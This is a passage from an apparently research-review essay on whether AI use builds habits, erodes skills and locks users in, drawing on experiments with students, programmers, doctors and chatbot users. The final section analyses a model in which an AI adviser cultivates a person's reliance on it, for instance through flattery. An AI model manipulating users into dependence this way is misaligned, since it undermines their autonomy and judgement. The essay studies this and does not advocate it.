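Some habits may not grow with every use, as a habit stock does. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *How Do Habits Form?*, studied annual health screenings among 4,799 university employees for three years. The researchers randomly varied the incentives for attending each year, so some people had a reason to go early, some late and some repeatedly.

Completing a first screening roughly doubled later attendance, raising it by 32 to 36 percentage points. Completing a second had no detectable further effect. Jones and colleagues conclude that a single experience is enough to establish this habit, and they reject models, including addiction, in which repetition strengthens it. When they analysed the same behaviour without using the random incentives, repetition appeared to strengthen the habit, presumably because people who choose to go twice are keener to begin with.

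If delegation works like this, Ruth's reliance on the assistant could jump once she lets it pay one bill and then level off, so the hundredth bill would make no difference. A habit stock can instead produce a long climb in reliance. However, a yearly appointment is very different from a tool that people open several times a day. A second screening might add nothing only because most of the effect of repetition fades within a year.

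One experiment on AI, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), also found a lasting effect from a single exposure. In 2024, the team chose about half of 31,000 research papers at random and emailed AI-written feedback to the researchers who wrote them. Over the next year, the team ran an AI detector on the abstracts of new papers by both groups of researchers. Among researchers who had shown little sign of using AI before, the detector attributed 15.0% of the text to AI if they had received the feedback and 14.2% if they had not.

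This difference is small. AI detectors are unreliable for any one author, but random assignment should spread their errors evenly across the groups. The effect looks more like learning than habit, because one email adds very little to a running total of past use, but a researcher can learn from it that AI feedback is worth having. Wang and colleagues found a significant effect only among groups likely to have had less access to good feedback, such as early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries, who had the most to gain from learning this.

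Other trials gave people AI and measured how they used it while they still had access. These trials can't separate habit from learning, but they show that use doesn't always increase. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen employees. Usage peaked at 55% when they first got access and then declined a little. Because the product was early and rather limited, usage could have declined even among people who form habits easily.

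According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba used an AI assistant more, on average, over the course of a trial. The increase came from agents following its suggestions completely, while partial use stayed about the same. This shift towards fuller delegation matters for gradual disempowerment whatever its cause. But it doesn't show that the agents formed a habit, because they would have behaved the same way if they had found the suggestions reliable.

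### Companions and emotional support

Researchers have done more experiments on using AI for company than on using it for tasks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group (22%) said they had carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 from the word-game group (62%).

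This is good evidence that chatbots are not unusually habit-forming. It doesn't show that they form no habit, because the games were popular and may be quite habit-forming themselves. A third group that did neither would have helped, as would records of what people did afterwards instead of their own reports.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives more cause for concern. In trials with 3,534 people, researchers adjusted how strongly AI models sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and dependence can develop when the two diverge. However, the trials measured what people intended to do, which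 is weaker evidence than what they actually did. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's participants did not return to their chatbot when they were free to do so.

A 28-day trial with 981 participants found a similar shift in preferences. The trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), produced 31,857 conversations, or about 32 per person. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among participants assigned to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT for five minutes a day, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% and preference for talking to AI about them rose by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among those who discussed impersonal topics.

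Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, but their explanation is that people find AI better at giving support than they expected, which is learning in the terms used here. The result also provides little evidence about delegation. The impersonal group used ChatGPT in the way closest to Ruth's, but the question was about emotional support, so it couldn't have detected a growing wish to hand over tasks.

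### What people mean by dependence

The longest follow-up of an experiment on AI use covers a year. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 89 people were asked to use an AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks in the summer of 2024, while 60 others carried on as usual. Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the participants again a year later for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026).

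Suh and colleagues found no detectable difference between the groups in dependence on AI or in problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. On a scale from 1 to 5, problematic use averaged 1.68 among people who had been told to use AI daily and 1.52 among the others. Only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint. If five weeks of daily use had started a runaway habit in most people, it should have been visible by then. A milder effect could have gone unnoticed, because a sample this small can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. They also didn't compare how often the two groups were using AI, which a test of habit needs to measure.

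Average dependence in the whole sample did rise over the 14 months, from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, even as people's attitudes to AI became less positive. AI systems improved greatly over that time, so dependence could have risen without any habit. How much people used AI also mattered less for problematic use than what they used it for. People who used it to manage their feelings or get through difficulties scored higher on problematic use.

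Scales of this kind may be a poor measure of the dependence that matters for delegation. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots but did not score as dependent on the existing scales. Many of those scales come from research on addiction. The one that Suh and colleagues adapted includes questions about losing sleep over AI and hiding how much one uses it. The young adults instead described dependence as a combination of constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over.

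The low scores in other surveys may have the same explanation. In *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025), 420 university students in Bogotá averaged about 65 out of 160 on a scale adapted from one for social media addiction. A student who had AI write all her essays could still get a low score if she slept well.

Questions borrowed from addiction research can also exaggerate the problem. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026) found that software engineers often think about using AI models and plan to use them more. In a smoker these would be signs of craving, but the engineers mainly associated their dependence with getting routine work done faster, and it is sensible to plan to use a good tool more often. A questionnaire about delegation would be more useful if it asked which tasks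 people have stopped doing themselves and whether they could still do them.

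## Does delegation erode skill, and does the skill return?

Several experiments have found that people who get answers from an AI while learning a skill tend to learn less of it. There is much less evidence that experts lose a skill they already have. One study of doctors found a sharp fall in skill, but a later study that followed doctors after they no longer had the AI found no lasting change.

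Reports of "deskilling" often mix up three effects. Suppose the AI at Ruth's office stops working for a day. A trainee who has always used it can't assess a flood claim because he never learned how. Ruth learned years ago, but she is now slower and misses things she once would have caught. A colleague could do the work as well as ever, but after months of AI help he finds it tedious and leaves the hard claims for tomorrow. Only Ruth has lost a skill, which is what deskilling strictly means. Her manager would see the same backlog in all three cases, but the trainee needs teaching, Ruth needs practice, and the colleague may only need a reason to try.

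### Learning with the answers at hand

The largest classroom experiment took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided about fifty maths classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, into three groups (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without help.

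The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. One had books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The last had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had been given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to offer hints instead of answers.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, a difference of about 5 marks out of 100 on an exam where the average was 32. Those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those with only books, so its hints prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't lead to better exam results.

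Bastani and colleagues think the pupils used GPT Base as a crutch, and the message pupils sent it most often was "What is the answer?" It could also have harmed their exam results by teaching them the wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only about half the time. But the harm was not detectably larger on topics where its reasoning was wrong.

Low effort is a less likely explanation here because the exam counted towards pupils' grades. But the exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the GPT Base pupils were still behind a month later.

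In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in working programmers. They asked 52 people to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower.

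The people who used AI weren't significantly faster on average, though all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

This was a small study, with a quiz at the end of a lesson of at most 35 minutes. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting participants to work without AI when told to. In an early pilot, 35% of those participants used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin switched to a different pool of participants and checked screen recordings.

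Both experiments are about acquiring a skill. The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and the pupils were still learning maths, although they had met the topics before.

### Giving up sooner

Adults who can work with fractions won't forget how in a quarter of an hour, so if they do worse straight after using AI, the cause is probably something other than lost skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this immediate effect, with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The table shows the results on those three problems, excluding participants who failed basic checks.

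| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The difference in skipping was significant again for reading.

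Giving up explains only part of the gap, because people who had used AI also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted. In the second experiment they solved roughly 79%, compared with 83% for the others. For reading, they solved about 83%, compared with 90%. Missed practice may explain some of this difference, because the people without AI had just worked through a set of similar problems.

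Participants also had little reason to persist, because Liu and colleagues told them that their pay didn't depend on their answers. Ruth's colleague might also give up on a quiet afternoon but keep trying if a customer were waiting. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without AI feels harder and delegating again becomes more attractive. In Becker and Murphy's model, this would be habit formation without any loss of skill. It is a conjecture, since the experiments measured how well people worked without AI, not how much they wanted it back. They also present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment. Fifteen minutes of fractions is limited evidence for that, although it does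 show that the effect can start quickly.

### Who is harmed

The harm falls mainly on people who ask for the answer. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as those who never had AI. The few who had AI but reported not using it solved the most, at 89%.

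Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how each programmer worked and sorted them by how they used the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then questioned it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI do everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
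| Asked a question or two, then had the AI write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. Half of the AI users therefore accounted for nearly all of the harm in this experiment. People who kept asking the AI to fix their errors scored lowest and were also the slowest.

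In both studies people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the keener ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups beforehand, but they tested them with three easy questions, which probably don't measure how curious someone is. Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots is stronger evidence because the pupils did not choose which one they got. An older experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, supports the same conclusion. Among 274 people practising maths, those who saw help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those with no help improved by about 2%.

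Ordinary AI without safeguards can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for studying and writing scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays when nobody had AI.

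This result differs from the Turkish one, seemingly because the students delegated a different part of the work. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and the test was about what they had read. In the Turkish classrooms, the chatbot did the practice problems, which were what the exam tested. The effect on a skill seems to depend on whether the AI takes over the activity that builds it. Contractor and Reyes' students may have missed some practice at drafting under pressure. Those who had the AI draft their essays handed in better ones at first, but had lost this advantage a week later when they wrote alone.

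This complicates the models from earlier sections. In Caosun and Aral's model, skill depends only on the share of work a person hands over. But two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers handed over all the code and learned more than anyone else, because they questioned the AI about it. Data on how much people use AI can't show whether they are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption mostly record people using skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether anyone is forming new ones. If Ruth's firm counted the claims its trainees sent to AI, the count wouldn't show whether they were learning to assess claims.

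People's own impressions are not a reliable measure of how AI affects their learning. The Turkish pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The undergraduates who used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, perhaps because a good effect is easier to judge.

Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to cause a greater loss of knowledge than the assistant they tested, because agents need fewer questions from the user. Some programmers in their study spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, and working out what to ask is a way to learn.

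### Experts who already had the skill

A study can show deskilling in the strict sense only if it includes people who were competent before they had AI and measures how they work without it afterwards. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) meets both conditions. It covers 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, who examine the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. In late 2021 the four Polish clinics where they worked introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

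The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The range of uncertainty for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

No one assigned the doctors to a group without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the kinds of patients seen. The clinics also became busier, and doctors in a hurry find less. The analysis includes 795 examinations from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after, including those done with AI.

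Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still used AI on some days and could have become less watchful on the days without it, like Ruth's colleague who no longer feels like trying. The number of advanced growths, the more dangerous kind, found per patient did not change.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of a similar AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations.

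| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors appear slightly better, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for who did each examination, because the doctors with the lowest detection rates did few of the later examinations. Three of the six experienced doctors improved and three declined, as one might expect from chance.

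For experienced doctors, the Norwegian study's margin of error only just excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. Their detection rate also didn't rise while they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it much and had little skill to lose. Because the study left out growths under 5 millimetres, it would have missed a decline in spotting the smallest ones. Both studies could be right if AI makes doctors overlook small growths but not large ones.

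A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years. Those who were already good at finding growths improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

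The most detailed account outside endoscopy is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital group that had introduced an AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. Within months, though, one doctor said "my intuition is rusting", and by the ninth month at least three of the staff who design the plans said they had become slower at designing them by hand.

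Most of this evidence is self-reported. During a workshop, the researchers informally asked a couple of planners to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. The workshops may also have encouraged the staff to see ordinary lapses as signs of decline. The observations of people at work are more convincing. One planner who used to make three or four candidate plans now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's plans looked good enough. She may have kept all her skill at that point, but she was getting less of the practice that maintains it.

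Research on airline pilots suggests that delegation erodes some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Schooler and two colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying seemed to do worse at these tasks. We can't be sure how much skill the pilots had lost, because they weren't tested before they used automation. But the pattern fits the experiments with students and programmers, in which people who stayed mentally involved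 were harmed less.

### How quickly a skill comes back

Nobody appears to have shown the same people losing a skill to AI and then regaining it. The Norwegian study comes closest. Its doctors had stopped using AI by the time of their last examinations, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might also have disappeared once they stopped using AI. But the study has no figures for how well the Norwegian doctors worked without AI while they were still using it, so they may have declined and recovered, or never declined.

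If the Polish result is a real loss of skill, Caosun and Aral's model implies that the skill would also return quickly. After the AI arrived, the doctors used it for just over half of their examinations. At the learning rate used for Ruth so far, 0.3 a year, they would have lost only about 4% of their skill in three months. Their detection rate fell by about a fifth, which would require a learning rate of 2 a year or more. The model applies the same rate to loss and recovery, so the doctors would regain half of what they had lost within about four months of working without AI.

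Skills may not fade and return at the same speed. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables. Relearning a list after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning it had, even though he had forgotten most of it. Psychologists call this difference savings. It suggests that the model underestimates how fast Ruth would recover her skill. Once her skill has halved, the model treats her the same as a trainee who has reached the halfway point for the first time, but she would probably improve faster than he would. Assessing an insurance claim is very different from reciting syllables, however, so the saving could be much larger or smaller.

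A trainee who never learned to assess a claim has no earlier skill to recover, so if he loses access to the AI, he needs a teacher as well as time. This makes failure to acquire a skill potentially more serious than deskilling, and it is also the effect with the best experimental support. However, the experiments so far cover only single lessons or a few sessions, and a trainee who learns less at first may catch up within days. The undergraduates who benefited from AI kept about three quarters of their gain for a week, and we need similar follow-ups of people whom AI had harmed.

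Some professionals keep in practice on their own initiative. One of the cancer specialists made at least one plan a week without AI. Another started a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed what the AI would propose before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. Such habits were rare, according to Ehsan and colleagues, who didn't measure whether they worked.

### The skills needed to check an AI

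Ruth could forget how to write a polite letter to a customer without losing any control over the AI, but if she can no longer tell when it has wrongly refused a claim, her approval means very little. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston says people should keep some skills whatever machines can do, such as verifying a calculation and analysing information.

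Of the experiments described here, only Shen and Tamkin's was designed around the skills people need to supervise AI. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code, partly because a quick search can correct small mistakes. Because debugging is needed for supervision, the wide gap there is more worrying than the average result. Still, a quiz about a library is only a stand-in for reviewing an AI's work, and the programmers did not have to accept or reject any.

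The Turkish experiment provides some direct evidence on how well pupils judge an AI's output, though this wasn't its main purpose. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that, on practice problems GPT Base always got right, pupils who had it scored 36 points out of 100 higher than those with books. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored about 9 points lower, so many must have copied its mistakes. "Cognitive surrender", a phrase from the title of Shaw and Nave's 2026 working paper on how AI is changing human reasoning, seems to describe this well. But these pupils were beginners who might have been unable to spot the errors anyway, so their results don't show that using AI had weakened their judgement.

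The medical studies measured how well doctors find growths alone. This is close to the skill they need to supervise an AI, because the AI marks only the growths it finds and doctors have to spot any it misses. Among the cancer specialists, experienced doctors sometimes ignored the AI's plan in unusual cases, while less experienced staff could be too confident in it even when a case was complex. One physicist who had been using the AI for months said its suggestions "all start to look 'right' to me, even when they're not perfect".

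Researchers could run a proper test of this fairly simply. They could give Ruth and her colleagues a batch of AI decisions with a known number of errors, pay them for each error they catch, and repeat the exercise after six months of heavy delegation and again after a month without AI. The payment would help separate lost skill from lack of effort, and the last round would show how much skill returns. No published study appears to have done this.

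## How strongly do suppliers and switching costs hold users in place?

How much Ruth relies on her assistant depends partly on the companies that sell it. They can make leaving easy or hard for her, and they may profit if she comes to need the assistant.

"Lock-in" can mean two things here. Ruth may find it hard to leave her provider because it holds her history and her connections to other accounts. Or she may be able to change providers easily but still be unable to manage without an assistant, just as households in many countries can easily change electricity supplier but can't do without power. Only dependence on AI itself bears directly on gradual disempowerment, since someone who moves from one assistant to another still delegates the same decisions. A provider's hold on its customers matters indirectly, because it affects how much the provider gains by making them dependent on AI.

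### Cheap at first, expensive later

A switching cost is what a user spends or loses by changing provider or stopping using AI. In 1987 the economist Paul Klemperer analysed competition between firms whose customers face such costs, and in 2007 he surveyed the subject with Joseph Farrell. These firms can invest, by charging little to win customers, or harvest, by charging more to customers who would find it hard to leave.

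Suppose it costs a company $120 a year to serve Ruth, and changing provider would take time and trouble that she values at $40. In her second year, the company can charge her up to $160 before she would do better with a rival that charges $120. Companies that foresee the extra $40 compete for it by cutting the first year's price to $80. Ruth then pays $240 over the two years, the same as she would have paid with no switching cost. She loses out if few companies compete for new customers, or if she signed up expecting the $80 price to last.

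The price of a habit-forming good can follow the same path for a different reason. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Triviza on a monopolist whose customers don't foresee their own habit. The monopolist sells below cost at first and above cost later, because early use makes customers willing to pay more.

A habit of delegating may tie Ruth to AI in general without tying her to one company, as a switching cost does. If she can change providers freely, a rival can profit from a habit that her first provider paid to create. Suppose a free month costs the provider $10, and the resulting habit is worth $30 in later profit to whichever company serves her. The free month is profitable on average only if the provider has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping her. If competition drives prices down to cost, no company earns the $30. Provider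 lock-in can therefore give a company a reason to make its users dependent on AI.

Easy switching doesn't necessarily reduce delegation, though. It pushes companies to offer cheaper and better assistants, and in Becker and Murphy's model a lasting price cut strengthens a habit. A monopolist that raised prices might lead some customers to make their own decisions again.

### How easily people change provider

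Keen users of AI tend to use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and the average was 2.8. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 2.6 AI products per person in a broader sample of American users.

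A second account makes leaving easier, but people may hardly use it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) looked at businesses that buy AI through Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these businesses still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. Microsoft offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so for many businesses the second model probably came from the same company as the first.

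Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would choose a cheaper one, 14 would move to a competitor, and 10 would stop using AI tools. If they all did as they said, OpenAI's revenue from them would fall by about a quarter, even if those who downgraded kept paying what they pay now. However, people's answers to such questions are a poor guide to what they will do. The ten who said they would give up AI seem especially unlikely to do so, since they could use a free version.

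Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible because a user only has to open another browser tab. That is reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but Ruth's assistant also monitors her bills, so switching would be harder for her. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what a customer would have to replace: conversation history and the personalisation built on it, the set-up of specialised tools, access rights for outside services, and links to other software.

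Companies have made conversation history much easier to move. Anthropic's Claude chatbot can now import what another assistant has remembered about a user. A reviewer did this by copying and pasting in less than a minute, according to Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds*. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced similar tools for its Gemini chatbot in March. Gemini users can also upload complete chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude, though the import may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

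Companies have an obvious reason to help customers import data and much less reason to help them export it. European data protection law gives people the right to move personal data they have provided to one service to another, but under regulators' guidance this right doesn't cover what a company has inferred from that data. Ruth could therefore demand her messages, but perhaps not the assistant's conclusion that she always picks the cheapest delivery.

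Software developers face a less visible cost when they switch AI providers during a long conversation. Their existing provider can keep its recent processing of the conversation in temporary storage, called a cache, and charge much less to continue. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same history to an existing provider with a cache and a new one without. AI companies bill by the token, a short piece of text. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the new provider charged about 20 times the existing provider's cached rate per token and split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together these imply a price about 28 times as high, although another part of the bill made the measured gap smaller. Without the existing provider's cache, the new provider was about 44% cheaper. The customer stops paying this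 penalty once the new provider has its own cache.

Ruth's connected accounts may be harder to replace than her chat history. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, removes some of the work of reconnecting them. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that providers still differ in how users sign in, choose models and control the system, so switching can become harder even while AI gets cheaper. To switch, Ruth would have to reconnect her bank and email, reset her spending limits, and learn what kinds of mistakes the new agent makes. Nobody appears to have measured how much this deters people from switching. Muse and Dots are so new that few customers have built up much to lose.

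### Loyalty and price among developers

There are better data on software developers, many of whom buy AI through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many companies. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their owners can license, handled about 80% of the tokens there, even though they cost on average six times as much as open models, which anyone can download and run. Taboga attributes the popularity of closed models partly to switching costs. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so differences in quality probably explain more of it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, concludes that many users will pay more for capability and reliability.

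Open models have since gained a lot of market share. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of those closed models still nearly tripled over the same six months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold and most of the new use went to other models. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many existing customers left. Some did, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to save several million dollars.

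Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used models change quickly. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had all come out since February. But much of this turnover happens between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models hardly changed.

They also compared companies that host the same open model, where quality should matter least. When one of these companies raised its price by 10%, its use fell by about 10% in the short run, a surprisingly small response for nearly identical products. Some customers may not check prices every day, much like Stigler and Becker's shopper who stays with one supplier. The estimate also partly reflects OpenRouter's own software, which often chooses the host for the customer.

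These developers' choices don't show whether they could do without AI. A firm that moves all its work from Claude to DeepSeek has left its provider but relies on AI as much as before.

### What people would accept to stop

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied dependence on AI more directly. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated how much it would take to pay users to give up AI for the month.

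| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average compensation for a month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated adult users in the US | 99 million | 115 million |
| Implied value to users in a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but the increase is large either way.

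The median, the sum at which half of users would accept, was about $11 in 2026. That is well below the price of a $20 subscription, so most users don't seem deeply dependent on AI. The average is much higher, at $124.50, because some people would need far more. About 12% turned down even $500, and they alone account for at least $60 of the average. The calculation caps each person's loss at $500, so the true average could be higher.

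A high figure can mean that AI does a lot for someone, that she can no longer cope without it, or both. Suppose Ruth's household paperwork took four hours a month before she had an assistant and takes one hour with it. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she would want $60 to go without the assistant for a month. Three years later she has lost track of her tariffs and would need eight hours to do the paperwork alone, so she would want $140. If she had never used the assistant, the paperwork would still take her four hours, so it still saves her only three. The extra $80 measures her dependence, but a survey would count it as a benefit.

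Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out "digital addiction" and any loss or gain of expertise. Their other results don't settle the question. Frequent use is the strongest predictor of a high valuation, as it would be under either explanation. The rise between the two surveys could reflect better AI, growing dependence or a change in who uses it. The number of products a person uses makes no significant difference after controlling for other characteristics, which may mean the products are close substitutes. If so, some users may be attached to having an assistant but care little which company supplies it.

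Asking about a year as well as a month might help. If Ruth is partly dependent, the first month without AI should be the worst, because her skill would gradually return and her habit would fade. So she should want less than twelve times the monthly sum to give it up for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that a year might instead require more than twelve times as much, but they asked only about one month. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, though, because someone who could manage without AI for a month might lose her job if she went without it for a year.

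The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody received the money or lost access. The respondents were people who take online surveys. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that some regular users really will give up AI for a moderate sum, but it left out anyone who wanted more.

### An adviser that gains from being followed

In most of the models so far, the user or her manager decides how much she delegates, and the assistant does what it is asked. In Oberman's model, an AI adviser chooses its messages partly to influence how much of its advice a person will follow later. It can only send messages, and the person can always ignore them.

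Reliance here is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next:

reliance next round = (1 − decay) × reliance + cultivation × (1 − reliance)

Decay is the share of reliance that fades each round. Cultivation is how strongly a message builds reliance, for instance through flattery. Cultivation acts only on the part of Ruth's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance cannot exceed 100%.

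Suppose decay is 5%, cultivation is 10%, and Ruth starts out ignoring the adviser. After one round her reliance is 10%. In the second round, she keeps 9.5 points of that, and the message adds a tenth of the remaining 90 points, bringing her reliance to 18.5%. It rises to 25.7% in the third round and 31.9% in the fourth, and eventually levels off at two thirds. If the adviser then stopped cultivating it, her reliance would halve in about 14 rounds.

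Ruth's reliance builds up and fades like Becker and Murphy's habit stock, but it depends on the adviser's messages rather than her own choices. Patience makes a smoker less likely to form a harmful habit, but it makes the adviser more likely to create reliance, because the adviser collects the later rewards.

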